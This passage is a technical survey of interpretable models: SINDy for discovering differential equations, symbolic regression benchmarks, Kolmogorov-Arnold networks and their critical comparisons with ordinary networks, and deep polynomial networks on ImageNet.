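Many physical laws are differential equations, which give the rate of change of each variable as a function of the variables' current values. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015), in *Discovering governing equations from data*, introduced a way to find such equations called SINDy, short for sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics. "Sparse" means that most of the coefficients are zero. The method has five steps:

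1. Record the variables at many moments, and measure or estimate their rates of change (their derivatives) at the same moments.
2. Choose a library of candidate terms, such as all products of the variables up to some degree, and compute the value of every term at every moment.
3. For each variable, fit its derivative as a weighted sum of the library terms by least squares.
4. Set every coefficient smaller than a cutoff λ to zero.
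5. Refit the terms that remain, and repeat the last two steps until no more terms drop out.

This is polynomial regression with most of the terms removed. Refitting matters because the first fit splits an effect among similar terms. Once some of them are removed, the coefficients of the remaining terms move closer to their true values.

The alternative is to try every subset of terms. A library of 10 terms has 1,024 subsets, but a library of 56 has about 7 × 10¹⁶. To choose λ, Brunton and colleagues suggest testing on held-out data and looking for the point beyond which extra terms barely improve the fit.

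### The Lorenz system

Their best-known example is a set of three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a simplified model of convection in the atmosphere. With the usual constants, and writing ẋ for the rate of change of x, they are

ẋ = 10(y − x),
ẏ = x(28 − z) − y,
ż = xy − (8/3)z.

Three variables at degree 2 give 10 candidate terms for each equation, so SINDy has 30 coefficients to estimate. Only 7 of them should be non-zero.

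| | 1 | x | y | z | x² | xy | xz | y² | yz | z² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ẋ | 0 | −10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ẏ | 0 | 28 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ż | 0 | 0 | 0 | −8/3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Brunton and colleagues made the task harder by including every term up to degree 5, which gives 56 candidates per equation and 168 coefficients in total. They simulated the system and recorded its state at about 100,000 moments. SINDy kept only the 7 correct terms and estimated their coefficients to within 0.03%, for example 27.998 for a true value of 28.

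A person can read the result directly. In the first equation, x moves towards y at a rate of ten times the gap between them, and the only interactions between variables in the model are the products xz and xy. The Lorenz system is still hard to predict far ahead because it is chaotic. Even with the exact equations, two runs that start almost identically soon differ completely. Brunton and colleagues therefore judged the model mainly by whether it reproduced the overall shape of the motion. They did not train a neural network on the same data, so we can't compare the accuracy of the two approaches here.

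### Noise and units

Brunton and colleagues also added random noise to the derivatives. SINDy still found the right terms when the noise had a variance of 10, helped by the very large number of measurements. As the noise increases, it starts picking the wrong terms before the coefficients of the right ones become very inaccurate. In another example, with noise in the measurements, SINDy found the right terms, but some coefficients were off by almost 8%.

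Noise in the variables is more harmful, because estimating a derivative amplifies it. If ẋ is estimated from the difference between measurements 0.001 before and 0.001 after each moment, a typical error of 0.1 in x, which ranges over about 40 units, becomes an error of about 71 in ẋ, whose typical size is only about 40. Brunton and colleagues smooth the derivative to reduce this problem. *A toolkit for data-driven discovery of governing equations in high-noise regimes* (2021) describes later variants, including one that averages the equation over stretches of time or space.

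The cutoff can also delete terms the model needs, because the size of a coefficient depends on the units. Recording all three Lorenz variables in units a hundred times smaller leaves the coefficients of x, y and z the same but shrinks those of xz and xy to −0.01 and 0.01. A cutoff of 0.05 would then delete both terms and leave a linear system, which cannot be chaotic. Rescaling the library terms to a common size before applying the cutoff avoids this.

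### The right coordinates

According to *Discovery of Nonlinear Multiscale Systems* (2018), SINDy works only if the measurements include the variables that drive the system and the library can express the law. Whether these conditions hold depends on the coordinates, which are the variables chosen to describe the system. The same law can be sparse in one set of coordinates and have many terms in another.

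A pendulum shows this well. In suitable units, its angle θ obeys θ̈ = −sin θ, where θ̈ is the rate of change of the angular speed. No polynomial in θ equals sin θ, so a polynomial library can only approximate the law. But if one records s = sin θ, c = cos θ and the angular speed ω, the law becomes

ṡ = cω, ċ = −sω, ω̇ = −s,

which has three terms and degree 2.

Brunton and colleagues' hardest example is the flow of a fluid past a cylinder. Their simulation described the flow with 292,500 numbers, one for each grid point. A degree-2 library in those numbers would have about 43 billion terms for each equation. They instead described the flow by the strengths of three patterns, and SINDy recovered equations with only degree-2 terms, which fits the known physics of fluids. They point out that experts had needed about 30 years to work out this behaviour. But SINDy was given the three patterns.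 Two came from a standard method equivalent to PCA, and the third came from the experts' solution.

The same example shows that SINDy can miss the true terms when the training data are too limited. Once the flow settles into a regular cycle, the third variable z is almost exactly x² + y², so the terms xz and x(x² + y²) have nearly the same value. When Brunton and colleagues trained only on settled flow, SINDy selected degree-3 terms, which describe that flow well but misrepresent how the flow reaches that state. This is another case of collinearity, and only data from outside the settled state can resolve it.

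### Searching over formulas

Symbolic regression drops the fixed library and searches over formulas that may include division, logarithms, sines and other operations. The traditional method is genetic programming, which starts with a population of random formulas and keeps those that fit best. It then makes new formulas by changing parts of the survivors or swapping parts between them, and repeats this for many rounds. Most good programs also adjust the constants in each formula numerically. Other methods extract formulas from trained networks, including Kolmogorov-Arnold networks.

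Researchers usually measure a formula's length by counting its nodes, meaning its operations, variables and constants. For example, 0.24 + 1.76 tanh x has six. The number of possible formulas grows so quickly with length that no program can check them all, and finding the best one is NP-hard.

La Cava, Orzechowski and colleagues (2021) introduced SRBench, the standard benchmark for symbolic regression, in *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance*. They tested 14 symbolic regression methods and 7 other machine learning methods on 252 problems. Some problems came from known equations, including more than 100 from Richard Feynman's physics lectures and a smaller set of differential equations known as the Strogatz problems. The rest were data tables with no known formula.

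### How often do they recover the true formula?

Later comparisons on the Feynman and Strogatz problems often count a problem as solved when the formula accounts for more than 99.9% of the variation in new data (an R² above 0.999). This is a strict test of accuracy, but a wrong formula can pass it. In *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery* (2022), Matsubara and colleagues measured accuracy and recovery of the true formula separately. They gave the Feynman problems more realistic ranges of values and, in one version, added irrelevant variables. For each of four methods, the table shows the percentage of problems on which it passed the accuracy test, then the percentage on which it found the true formula.

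| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSR (a network trained afresh on each problem) | 76.7 / 10.0 | 45.0 / 0 | 22.0 / 2.0 |
| uDSR (DSR combined with other methods) | 53.3 / 10.0 | 37.5 / 7.5 | 12.0 / 0 |
| PySR (genetic programming) | 20.0 / 20.0 | 10.0 / 5.0 | 2.0 / 0 |
| E2E (a network trained in advance) | 16.7 / 0 | 12.5 / 0 | 10.0 / 0 |

DSR, the most accurate method, produced the wrong formula on most of the problems where it passed the accuracy test. PySR passed far less often, but on the easy problems it found the true formula about as often as it passed. So a very good fit is weak evidence that a formula is the real law, at least when irrelevant variables are present.

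Imai Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025), in *Call for Action*, updated SRBench with 25 symbolic methods and 24 datasets. Twelve of the datasets are small and mostly based on established scientific laws, and some of these use real measurements. The methods recovered only one law from first principles, Henrietta Leavitt's relation between the brightness of certain stars and the logarithm of their pulsation period. This relation is linear, so finding it takes very little search.

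Under Johannes Kepler's third law, a planet's year is proportional to its distance from the sun raised to the power 1.5. The closest formula found from the six planets Kepler knew was 1.98 tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78, where a is the rescaled distance. Its R² is 1.00 to two decimals, but tanh levels off, so the formula limits how long a year can be. With the rescaling undone, it gives Uranus, which was not in the data, a year of less than 40 Earth years, while the true figure is 84. For Isaac Newton's law of gravitation, the closest formula has an R² of 0.90 and omits the distance between the two bodies.

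The benchmark may be partly to blame. Imai Aldeia and colleagues first standardised every dataset, which normally means subtracting each variable's average and dividing by its spread. A straight line stays a straight line after this, but Kepler's simple power becomes the power of a sum, with several extra constants. The methods therefore had to find longer equations than the original laws.

The most recent results are better, at least on accuracy. In *Improving Neural Symbolic Regression with a Diverse Prior and Post-training Alignment*, Otte, Franke and Hutter (2026) trained a transformer called RASR on about 62 million artificial tables to produce candidate formulas for a new table, much as TabPFN produces predictions. They then trained it further, rewarding accuracy on held-back data and penalizing long formulas. The table gives the percentage of runs with R² above 0.999. Flash-ANSR is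 another pretrained network, and Operon uses genetic programming.

| Method | Strogatz, no noise | Strogatz, 10% noise | Feynman, no noise | Feynman, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RASR | 99.3 | 65.0 | 78.9 | 72.5 |
| Flash-ANSR | – | 41.4 | 89.5 | 70.5 |
| Operon | 86.4 | 5.0 | 85.2 | – |

RASR handles noise much better on the Strogatz problems, which are closest to what SINDy does. But this is again the accuracy test, and Matsubara and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that RASR finds the true equations 99.3% of the time. Specialised science also remains difficult. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) describes a test of 12 methods on 28 cosmology datasets, in which most methods did poorly.

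### Accuracy when nobody knows the formula

On SRBench datasets with no known formula, symbolic regression was competitive with black-box models. *SRBench++*, a follow-up in which experts also interpreted the formulas, summarises the 2021 result as showing that recent methods based on genetic programming tended to perform best. The comparison also included boosted trees and a feedforward network. According to findings Langdon quotes in a bibliography of genetic programming, Operon, GP-GOMEA and DSR together gave the best trade-offs between accuracy and simplicity.

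The result is weaker than it looks. Imai Aldeia and colleagues report that half of these tables were variants of the Friedman problems, which biased the results. Friedman problems are artificial datasets generated from a formula, so they probably favour methods that search for one. The comparison also predates TabPFN. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, symbolic regression ranked behind explainable boosting machines.

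The 2025 edition limits the Friedman problems to a quarter of its 12 tables with no known formula. It also excludes tables on which linear regression or every earlier method reached an R² above 0.99. No method performed best on all 12. Ten of the tables have 1,000 rows or fewer, which should help short formulas because a small model class has less estimation error. *SymbolicArena* (2026) also reduces benchmark size, cutting 664 tasks to 50 and checking that the smaller set still represents the full one.

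On the 12 tables, RASR had the best average rank of 28 methods, with formulas averaging 27 nodes. On average, the lowest error from any method was 7.4% below RASR's. Versions with a stronger penalty on length produced formulas of 18 and 10 nodes but were less accurate. EQL, a small neural network that uses mathematical operations as its activation functions, ranked close behind RASR, but its formulas were about five times as long. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 comparison includes boosted trees or TabPFN, so they don't show how much less accurate a 27-node formula is than the best black-box model.

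A formula of that length may also mean little to a reader. For measurements of supernovae, the 2025 benchmark lists a 29-node formula with an R² of 1.00 that multiplies and divides several shifted sines, one of them containing x·e⁻ˣ. The formula is analysable, since one can compute with it, differentiate it and plot it, but it doesn't suggest an explanation. Otte and colleagues acknowledge that a formula's length doesn't measure what it means to an expert.

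### Pixels and text

Short equations work when a few terms account for almost all of the signal. Nobody knows such an equation for recognising a cat from pixels. The cat can appear anywhere in the picture, so an equation in the raw pixels needs terms for every position, and each term contributes very little. Deleting the terms with small coefficients would therefore remove much of the signal along with the noise. The best polynomial on MNIST used thousands of terms for each digit, and there is no evidence that ten would have been enough.

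The search also becomes much harder as the number of variables grows. There are 59,049 ways to fill ten variable positions in a formula when choosing from three variables, but about 9 × 10²⁸ when choosing from 784 pixels. RASR accepts at most 11 features.

Text doesn't come as meaningful numbers. A program can number the words in a dictionary, but arithmetic on these numbers is meaningless, because adding 1 to a word's number gives an unrelated word. Word counts are meaningful features, but a collection like Newsgroups has far too many of them for such a search, and they discard word order.

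Short formulas for such tasks may still exist. As with parity, a different encoding of the input might make the formula short. A cat, for example, might have a short description in terms of ears, whiskers and fur, but it is difficult to detect those features from pixels.

### Learning the coordinates with a network

Champion, Lusch and colleagues (2019), in *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations*, used an autoencoder to find suitable coordinates. An autoencoder has an encoder network, which compresses each input to a few numbers, and a decoder network, which is trained to rebuild the input from them. An ordinary autoencoder can use any numbers that allow a good reconstruction. Champion and colleagues trained theirs together with a SINDy model and penalised four things: poor reconstruction, wrong rates of change in the compressed numbers, wrong rates of change in the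 rebuilt input, and large SINDy coefficients. These penalties push the encoder towards coordinates in which the equation is short.

The researchers first mixed the Lorenz system's three variables and their cubes into 128 measurements to disguise it. The method compressed these to three numbers and found an equation with 7 terms. It didn't look like the Lorenz equations, but a change of variables turned it into nearly the same form. The researchers knew which form to aim for, but a scientist studying an unknown system wouldn't know whether the short equation had a more natural version.

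The example closest to ordinary images was a simulated video of a pendulum, with the bob shown as a blurred spot. The network had to reduce each frame to one number. In five of ten training runs, the method found the correct equation, z̈ = −sin z. This shows that the method can recover a short equation from raw pixels, though the video contained a single moving object and the researchers chose the number of coordinates in advance.

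In this approach, the equation is readable but the encoder is not, the same division as in the bird experiment. For the pendulum, one can check that z tracks the angle, but for a system that nobody understands, z may not correspond to any known quantity.

Champion and colleagues' method needs almost noise-free data because it relies on derivatives. *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification* (2026) adds another network to separate the noise from the signal, but that network is also uninterpretable. The encoder may also fail on inputs far from its training data. In that case, Champion and colleagues suggest keeping the equation and retraining only the autoencoder, which should be easier than learning both again.

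## Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

Symbolic regression struggles with many variables because it searches over whole formulas. A Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) is a network of one-variable curves trained by gradient descent. After training, a person can inspect the curves and replace them with named functions, such as sines or logarithms, to get a formula. *KAN* (Liu, Wang et al., 2024) introduced the current version and claimed that it was both more accurate and more interpretable than ordinary networks on small scientific tasks.

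A KAN replaces the weight on each connection of an ordinary network with a learned curve, and its nodes only add. Node j in the next layer computes

Σᵢ φⱼᵢ(xᵢ),

where φⱼᵢ is the curve on the connection from node i. With one layer and one output, this is an additive model without pairwise terms. Further layers apply new curves to the sums, which lets features interact. Liu and colleagues describe a network by its number of nodes per layer, so a [2, 5, 1] KAN has two features, five hidden nodes, one output and 15 curves.

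### The theorem

Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved in the 1950s that every continuous function of n features, each between 0 and 1, can be written exactly as

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_q Φ_q( Σ_p φ_qp(x_p) ),

where q runs from 1 to 2n + 1, p runs from 1 to n, and every Φ and φ is a continuous function of one variable. This is a two-layer KAN with 2n + 1 hidden nodes. A function of two features needs only 15 curves, however complicated it is.

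The curves in the Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem can be so jagged that they are fractal. No finite amount of data would determine such a curve, and nobody could interpret it. The inner curves can also be the same for every function f, in which case they contain no information about f. Federico Girosi and Tomaso Poggio argued in 1989 that the theorem was therefore irrelevant to neural networks.

Liu and colleagues accept that the two-layer form is impractical and use deeper networks instead. For example, exp(sin(x₁² + x₂²) + sin(x₃² + x₄²)) takes three layers of smooth curves: squares, then sines, then an exponential. They may be right that it has no smooth two-layer version. But Anatoli Vitushkin proved in 1954 that some smooth functions of three variables cannot be built from equally smooth functions of two variables, at any depth. This limit also applies to networks built from one-variable curves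 and addition, which are special cases of two-variable functions. Liu and colleagues assume that most functions in science can be built from layers of smooth curves.

### Splines

Each curve in a KAN is a spline, a chain of polynomial pieces joined at grid points. In a cubic spline, each piece has degree 3, and neighbouring pieces have the same value, slope and curvature where they meet. Splines avoid some of the problems of single high-degree polynomials. For example, a spline with two straight pieces that meet at 0 can reproduce |x| exactly, which no single polynomial can do.

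Each spline is a weighted sum of small bump-shaped functions called B-splines. A cubic spline with G intervals has G + 3 of them, each covering at most four neighbouring intervals, so changing one weight changes the curve only over those intervals. Liu and colleagues also add a multiple of SiLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, to each curve. During training, they can increase the number of intervals without starting again by fitting a new spline to the old one.

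"KAN: Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks" proves that if a function has a representation with smooth enough curves, cubic splines with G intervals can approximate it with an error of at most C/G⁴. Doubling G divides this bound by 16, regardless of the number of features. However, the constant C depends on the function and its representation, and the theorem doesn't say that training will find the right curves. In a test with two features, the average error fell more slowly, roughly as 1/G³. Finer grids also overfit. With 1,000 training examples, the test error of a network with two inputs, five hidden nodes and one output was lowest at about 50 intervals and then rose.

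### From curves to a formula

To get a formula out of a KAN, a user starts with a network that is larger than necessary and trains it with two penalties. One penalises the average size of each curve's output, and the other is lower when a few curves account for most of the total output size. The software then deletes any hidden node whose largest incoming or outgoing curve is below a threshold. For each remaining curve, the user picks a function f from a list, or accepts a suggestion, and the software fits the numbers a, b, c and d in c·f(ax + b) + d. A final round of training adjusts these numbers.

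Liu and colleagues recover a formula from a Kolmogorov-Arnold network trained on data from exp(sin(πx) + y²). Pruning reduces the network from five hidden nodes to one, leaving three learned curves that look like a sine, a parabola and an exponential. Replacing each curve with the function it resembles gives the correct formula. Unlike most symbolic regression, this method still gives the user the curves when no formula fits.

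Multiplication is less direct, because the nodes of a KAN can only add. When Liu and colleagues trained a network on f(x, y) = xy, pruning left two hidden nodes, and the curves were straight lines and parabolas based on the identity

2xy = (x + y)² − x² − y².

The first layer computes h₁ = x + y with two straight lines and h₂ = x² + y² with two parabolas. The second layer computes ½h₁² − ½h₂. For x = 3 and y = 4, h₁ is 7 and h₂ is 25, so the output is 24.5 − 12.5 = 12.

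A polynomial represents xy with a single coefficient of 1, while a reader of the KAN has to inspect six curves and recognise the identity that combines them into xy. The curves are also not unique, since the same two-node network could make identical predictions with different curves by computing ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)². For positive numbers, one node is enough, because xy = exp(log x + log y).

In a two-layer KAN, features interact only where an outer curve bends. The rate at which the effect of x changes with y is

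Σ_q Φ_q″(h_q) · φ_qx′(x) · φ_qy′(y),

where h_q is the sum at hidden node q. If Φ_q is a straight line, node q contributes no interaction at all. This makes some functions much easier to read than they are as polynomials. For example, a KAN can replace the million or so terms of 20-bit parity with 20 identical straight lines, which add the bits, and one zigzag curve for the total.

### The original claims

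Liu and colleagues compared KANs with ordinary feedforward networks on formulas, a differential equation and a problem from the mathematics of knots.

| Task | KAN | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| 15 special functions of two variables | lower error on all 15, typically by a factor of about 5 | higher error on all 15 |
| 27 physics formulas from Feynman's lectures | lower error on 18 | lower error on 9 |
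| Poisson equation, squared error | 10⁻⁷ with about 100 weights | 10⁻⁵ with about 10,000 weights |
| Signature of a knot, % correct | 81.6 with about 200 weights | 78.0 with about 300,000 weights |

The special functions, such as Bessel functions, often oscillate, which suits splines. Liu and colleagues call KANs and ordinary networks comparable on average on the Feynman formulas. The count of 18 to 9 overstates KANs' advantage because it takes the best of three versions for each formula. They also trained each network to satisfy the Poisson equation, which describes quantities such as electric potential, at many points of a square. The true solution was sin(πx)sin(πy²), and they acknowledge that such a simple solution may favour KANs. Their KANs also took about ten times as long to train as ordinary networks.

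The knot result is the weakest evidence about accuracy, though it looks the most impressive. A knot is a closed loop in space, and mathematicians describe it by invariants, quantities that stay the same however one deforms the loop. The task was to predict one invariant, the signature, from 17 others. The ordinary network used for comparison came from an earlier DeepMind study, which aimed to find a relation between the invariants, not to use few weights. Liu and colleagues themselves report that, soon after the KAN results appeared, a group at Georgia Tech reached 80% accuracy with an ordinary network of 60 weights.

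The knot network is still a good example of a readable model. It has only 31 curves, and a plot that fades out the weak ones shows that the signature depends mainly on three invariants, written μᵣ, μᵢ and λ. Mathematicians working with DeepMind had found the same three by other means, and arrived at the formula λμᵣ/(μᵣ² + μᵢ²), which predicts 83.1% of signatures correctly. The most accurate formula that Liu and colleagues extracted automatically reached 84.0%, but it nests exponentials, a sine, a tangent and an arctangent, and doesn't suggest why it works. When they assumed that the answer was a ratio of polynomials, they got

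4.76λμᵣ / (3.09μᵢ + 6.05μᵣ² + 3.54μᵢ²),

which is close to the mathematicians' formula and scores 82.8%. They also searched for relations among all 18 invariants. The search recovered known relations, including one that is true by definition, but no new ones.

The physics example concerns materials in which electrons either spread out or stay trapped. In one model, the boundary between the two cases is αE + 2λ − 2 = 0, where E is the electron's energy and α and λ describe the material. After a user restricted the curves to lines and parabolas, a KAN that classified 98.9% of cases correctly gave the boundary

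1.52E² + 21.06αE + 0.66E + 3.55α² + 0.91α + 45.13λ − 54.45 = 0.

Dividing by 21.06 gives αE + 2.14λ − 2.59 plus four smaller terms, so the main structure is right but the constant is off by almost a third. The formula is a degree-2 polynomial in three variables, so it has at most 10 coefficients and could be fitted without a KAN. In a harder model, the true boundary was E + eᵖ − λ cosh p = 0, where p is a property of the material. The automatic formula was again a long nest of functions, and to get a simpler one, the user had to guess which curves were parabolas or hyperbolic cosines.

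The case for readability is therefore strongest when the network is small and its user already knows the subject. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Kronecker Coefficients* (2025) used KANs in this way on a problem in algebra. Its smallest network was a single curve, with accuracy in the low to mid 80s percent, and the curve had a similar shape for every problem size.

### Matching the number of weights and the computation

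Comparing a KAN with an ordinary network of the same shape is misleading because each connection in the KAN is a curve, which needs more weights and more arithmetic. By the formulas in *KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024), a connection with cubic pieces and five intervals has 11 weights and takes about 262 arithmetic operations, compared with one weight and two operations in an ordinary network. Yu and colleagues therefore trained both kinds of network at many sizes and compared them first at equal numbers of weights, then at equal amounts of arithmetic.

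| Task | Datasets | Equal weights | Equal arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular data | 8 | ordinary network ahead on 6, KAN on 1 | ordinary network generally ahead |
| Images | 8 | ordinary network ahead on all | ordinary network ahead on all |
| Audio | 2 | ordinary network ahead on both | ordinary network ahead on both |
| Text | 2 | ordinary network ahead on 1, KAN slightly ahead on 1 | ordinary network ahead on 1, slightly ahead on the other |
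| Formulas | 8 | KAN ahead on 7 | KAN ahead on 2, ordinary network on 1 |

KANs had a clear advantage only on formulas, and most of it disappeared when both networks used the same amount of arithmetic. The formulas came from the set of special functions on which Liu and colleagues had reported that KANs always won.

Except on formulas, Yu and colleagues' main tests used networks with only one or two hidden layers and mostly trained them for 20 passes through the data. They recorded each network's best score on the test set, which makes both kinds of network look better than they are. They also used a different optimiser from Liu and colleagues, but when they repeated four of the tests with the original optimiser, the winners were largely the same.

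Yu and colleagues then used learned splines as the activation functions in ordinary networks. These networks matched or beat KANs on all eight formula tasks, and caught up with them on the tabular datasets where KANs had done well. On images, the splines made little difference. So the accuracy on formulas seems to come from learning the curves, and doesn't require a separate curve on every connection. Separate curves make a network easier to interpret mainly in the first layer, where each curve's input is a feature that a person may understand.

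KANs can forget old tasks when they learn new ones. Liu and colleagues originally suggested that they might not, because each spline coefficient affects only a small part of a curve, and confirmed this on a curve with five peaks. In a harder test, Yu and colleagues trained networks on the digits 0 to 2, then 3 to 5, then 6 to 9. With about 400,000 weights, the KAN finished with 0%, 0% and 95.1% accuracy on the three groups, and the ordinary network with 74.5%, 64.6% and 87.7%. New images of digits share many pixel values with old ones, so training on them changes the same parts of the curves.

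### Results since 2025

Later comparisons have mixed results, partly because researchers tune the ordinary networks to different degrees. *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026) found KANs more accurate on 9 of 12 structured datasets, but this doesn't show whether they would still lead with equal computation. In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), the best ordinary network was slightly but consistently more accurate than the best KAN, which was much smaller and faster to train.

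*Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark* (2026) shows how much the baseline matters. The task was to find the lowest-energy state of a physical system. A KAN reached an energy 0.0009 lower than an ordinary network with default settings. Against an ordinary network with a different activation function and a tuned learning rate, the difference was below 0.0001, and which network did better depended on whether training was measured in passes through the data or in seconds. KANs were more parameter-efficient in networks with about 400 to 10,000 weights.

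New versions of KANs mostly try to reduce the computation that so many curves require. *Lookup multivariate Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) uses lookup tables for functions of several variables, and reports better efficiency than carefully trained ordinary networks at approximating general functions. The Kolmogorov-Arnold Transformer shares each learned curve among a group of connections, and has reportedly achieved strong results on image classification. *KANLib* (2026) still described the amount of computation as a barrier to research.

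*Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* (Alves and Vicente, 2026) reports the most thorough test of KANs on language. Language models are usually transformers, in which attention layers pass information between words and feedforward layers then process each word separately. Alves and Vicente replaced the feedforward layers with several kinds of KAN. They trained each main version, which had about 13.8 million weights, ten times on BabyLM, a collection of 10 million words. The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. BLiMP and its supplement test whether a model gives the acceptable sentence in a pair a higher probability, and random guessing scores 50%.

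| Feedforward layer | Loss | BLiMP, % | Supplement, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU, common in large language models | 3.770 | 63.03 | 54.11 |
| KAN with degree-3 polynomials | 3.781 | 62.77 | 53.95 |
| KAN with ratios of polynomials | 3.800 | 63.13 | 54.02 |
| Older standard layer (GELU) | 3.820 | 62.44 | 54.42 |

These two KANs perform about as well as the ordinary networks here, but they share learned curves among groups of units and otherwise use ordinary weight matrices. This makes them closer to ordinary networks with learned activation functions than to the readable networks in the knot example. The KAN with a separate spline on every connection did worse, scoring about 59% on a shorter form of BLiMP where the others scored about 63%.

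KANs fell behind again in larger models. With about 286 million weights and equal training steps, the better of two KANs that used ratios of polynomials needed 5% more bits than a SwiGLU network to encode each byte of text. It also processed text at little more than half the speed. Each model was trained only once and fairly briefly, so these results don't rule out KANs at that size. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes that nobody has yet convincingly demonstrated KANs at the scale of large language models.

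### Reading 884,736 curves

Alves and Vicente also examined every curve in a small language model trained on conversations with a fictional fish. Its six feedforward layers had a separate spline on each connection, 884,736 in all. About 88% of the curves were clearly non-linear, and fewer than 1% did almost nothing.

When each spline had only two intervals, 93 to 97% of the 50 most active curves in each layer closely matched one of six simple functions, which included a parabola, a cubic and tanh. The match was most often a cubic. With five intervals, only 18.7% of the curves had a match, and with ten, 13.3%. A two-interval curve has so little freedom that about 63% of the most active curves had a match even in an untrained network. Training did make the curves simpler, but much of their apparent readability came from having so few intervals. The loss was also lowest with two intervals, so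 the simpler curves did not reduce accuracy here.

Knowing that a cubic closely matches a curve reveals little about what the curve is for. In the knot network, each first-layer curve takes as input a quantity that mathematicians have studied. In the language model, the input is one of 384 numbers from the attention layer, and nobody knows what most of them mean, so a person can see exactly how a curve transforms its input without learning anything about words or grammar.

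There are also far too many curves to interpret. Alves and Vicente could delete the least active 20 to 25% with almost no increase in the loss, but more than 660,000 remained. They could prune about the same share from an ordinary network.

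## Deep polynomial networks on ImageNet

Kolmogorov-Arnold networks did worse than ordinary networks on all eight image datasets in Yu and colleagues' comparison. Polynomial networks have done much better on images. They have layers like an ordinary network, but their non-linearity comes from multiplying weighted sums together instead of from activation functions. Researchers often test them on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories and another 50,000 for testing.

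### From Ivakhnenko's networks to MONet

Polynomial networks are more than fifty years old. Ivakhnenko (1971), in *Polynomial Theory of Complex Systems*, built them from small units that each take two inputs and compute

a₀ + a₁xᵢ + a₂xⱼ + a₃xᵢxⱼ + a₄xᵢ² + a₅xⱼ².

The algorithm trains one layer at a time. For each pair of features, it uses least squares to fit a unit's six coefficients to predict the answer. It then tests every unit on held-out data, discards the poor ones, and passes the outputs of the rest to the next layer. Ivakhnenko compared this to plant breeding, in which growers sow many seeds, keep the best plants and cross them. He warned that too many generations make the result worse, so the final model is the best unit from any layer.

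As in a network of squaring units, each layer doubles the degree. In the preface to the paper, the editor mistakenly adds two per layer instead. Ivakhnenko reported that very complex systems could need polynomials of degree up to 64, which require six layers. A unit in the sixth layer depends on at most 64 features. That may be enough for the British economy, one of his examples, but not for photographs. The first layer also needs a unit for every pair of features, or 306,936 units for a 28×28 greyscale image.

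Π-nets ("pi-nets") removed the restriction to pairs. In their simplest version, which Chrysos, Moschoglou and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, define step by step, each unit computes a product of weighted sums of the whole input z:

⟨u₁, z⟩ · (1 + ⟨u₂, z⟩) · (1 + ⟨u₃, z⟩) · … · (1 + ⟨u_N, z⟩).

Multiplying this out gives terms of every degree from 1 to N, but the unit has only N vectors of weights. This low-rank factorisation, like the one in SPAM, makes high degrees practical. Stacking reaches high degrees with even fewer weights, since N blocks of degree 2 give a network of degree 2ᴺ.

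Chrysos and colleagues used Π-nets to generate pictures of faces and clothes without activation functions between the layers. On ImageNet, they cut the error of ResNet-50 from 23.5% to 22.8% by adding products to it, but they passed the products through tanh to stabilise training, so the resulting network is not a polynomial. Without any activation functions, a Π-net modelled on the smaller ResNet-18 classified 65.3% of the photographs correctly, compared with 69.8% for ResNet-18.

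Chrysos, Wang and colleagues (2023) report these last two figures in *Regularization of polynomial networks for image recognition*. When they removed the activation functions from ResNet18 without replacing them, its accuracy fell to 20.5%. Without activation functions, ResNet18 is close to a linear model of the pixels. Chrysos, Georgopoulos and colleagues (2021) had made the same point in theory in *Augmenting Deep Classifiers with Polynomial Neural Networks*, where they classified ResNet as degree 1, ignoring activation functions. So products recovered most of what activation functions contribute, even before anyone had worked out how to train polynomial networks well.

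The 2023 paper closed the remaining gap to ResNet18 with stronger regularisation. Its polynomial networks start with smaller weights and normalise (rescale) their intermediate results. Training switches off random patches of these results and sets the target confidence in the correct category slightly below 100%. The networks also use max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch. They have degree 256 and reached 70.2% on ImageNet.

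That matches ResNet18, but the comparison has two weaknesses. First, the ResNet18 did not get the extra regularisation, which may also explain why the polynomial network beat it by almost nine points on STL-10, a dataset with few labelled images. Second, the polynomial network uses max pooling, which is not a polynomial operation. The larger of a and b equals b + max(0, a − b), so max pooling reintroduces the kink in ReLU.

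MONet was the next large step. Cheng, Chrysos and colleagues (2024), in *Multilinear Operator Networks*, cut each image into patches, describe each patch with a list of numbers, and apply layers of the form

C[(AX) * (BDX) + AX],

where X holds the patches, the other letters are matrices of weights, and * is the element-wise product, which multiplies two arrays entry by entry. The AX at the end keeps a linear term. B and D are narrow matrices, so one of the two multiplied branches has a lower rank than the other. Each block has two such layers and multiplies the degree by up to 4.

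The larger MONet has 32.9 million weights and reached 81.3%, eleven points above the 2023 networks. Size explains only part of the gain, since a MONet with 10.3 million weights, fewer than the 2023 networks have, still reached 77.0%. MONet's designers called it on par with modern networks, and it did match some of them. ConvNeXt-T, an ordinary convolutional network from 2022, had already done better, reaching 82.1% with 29 million weights. In 2025, a polynomial network called DTTN reached 82.4% with 36 million weights.

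### The layers of PolyNeXt

*Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* (Wang, Gregory and Chrysos, 2026) took a simpler approach. It built a network called PolyNeXt from MetaFormer, an existing template for image networks, by replacing the template's non-linear parts with products.

A MetaFormer network divides the image into a grid and stores a list of numbers, called channels, for each position. Its layers alternate between combining information from different positions and combining the channels at each position. The network repeats this pattern in four stages, with a coarser grid and more channels each time.

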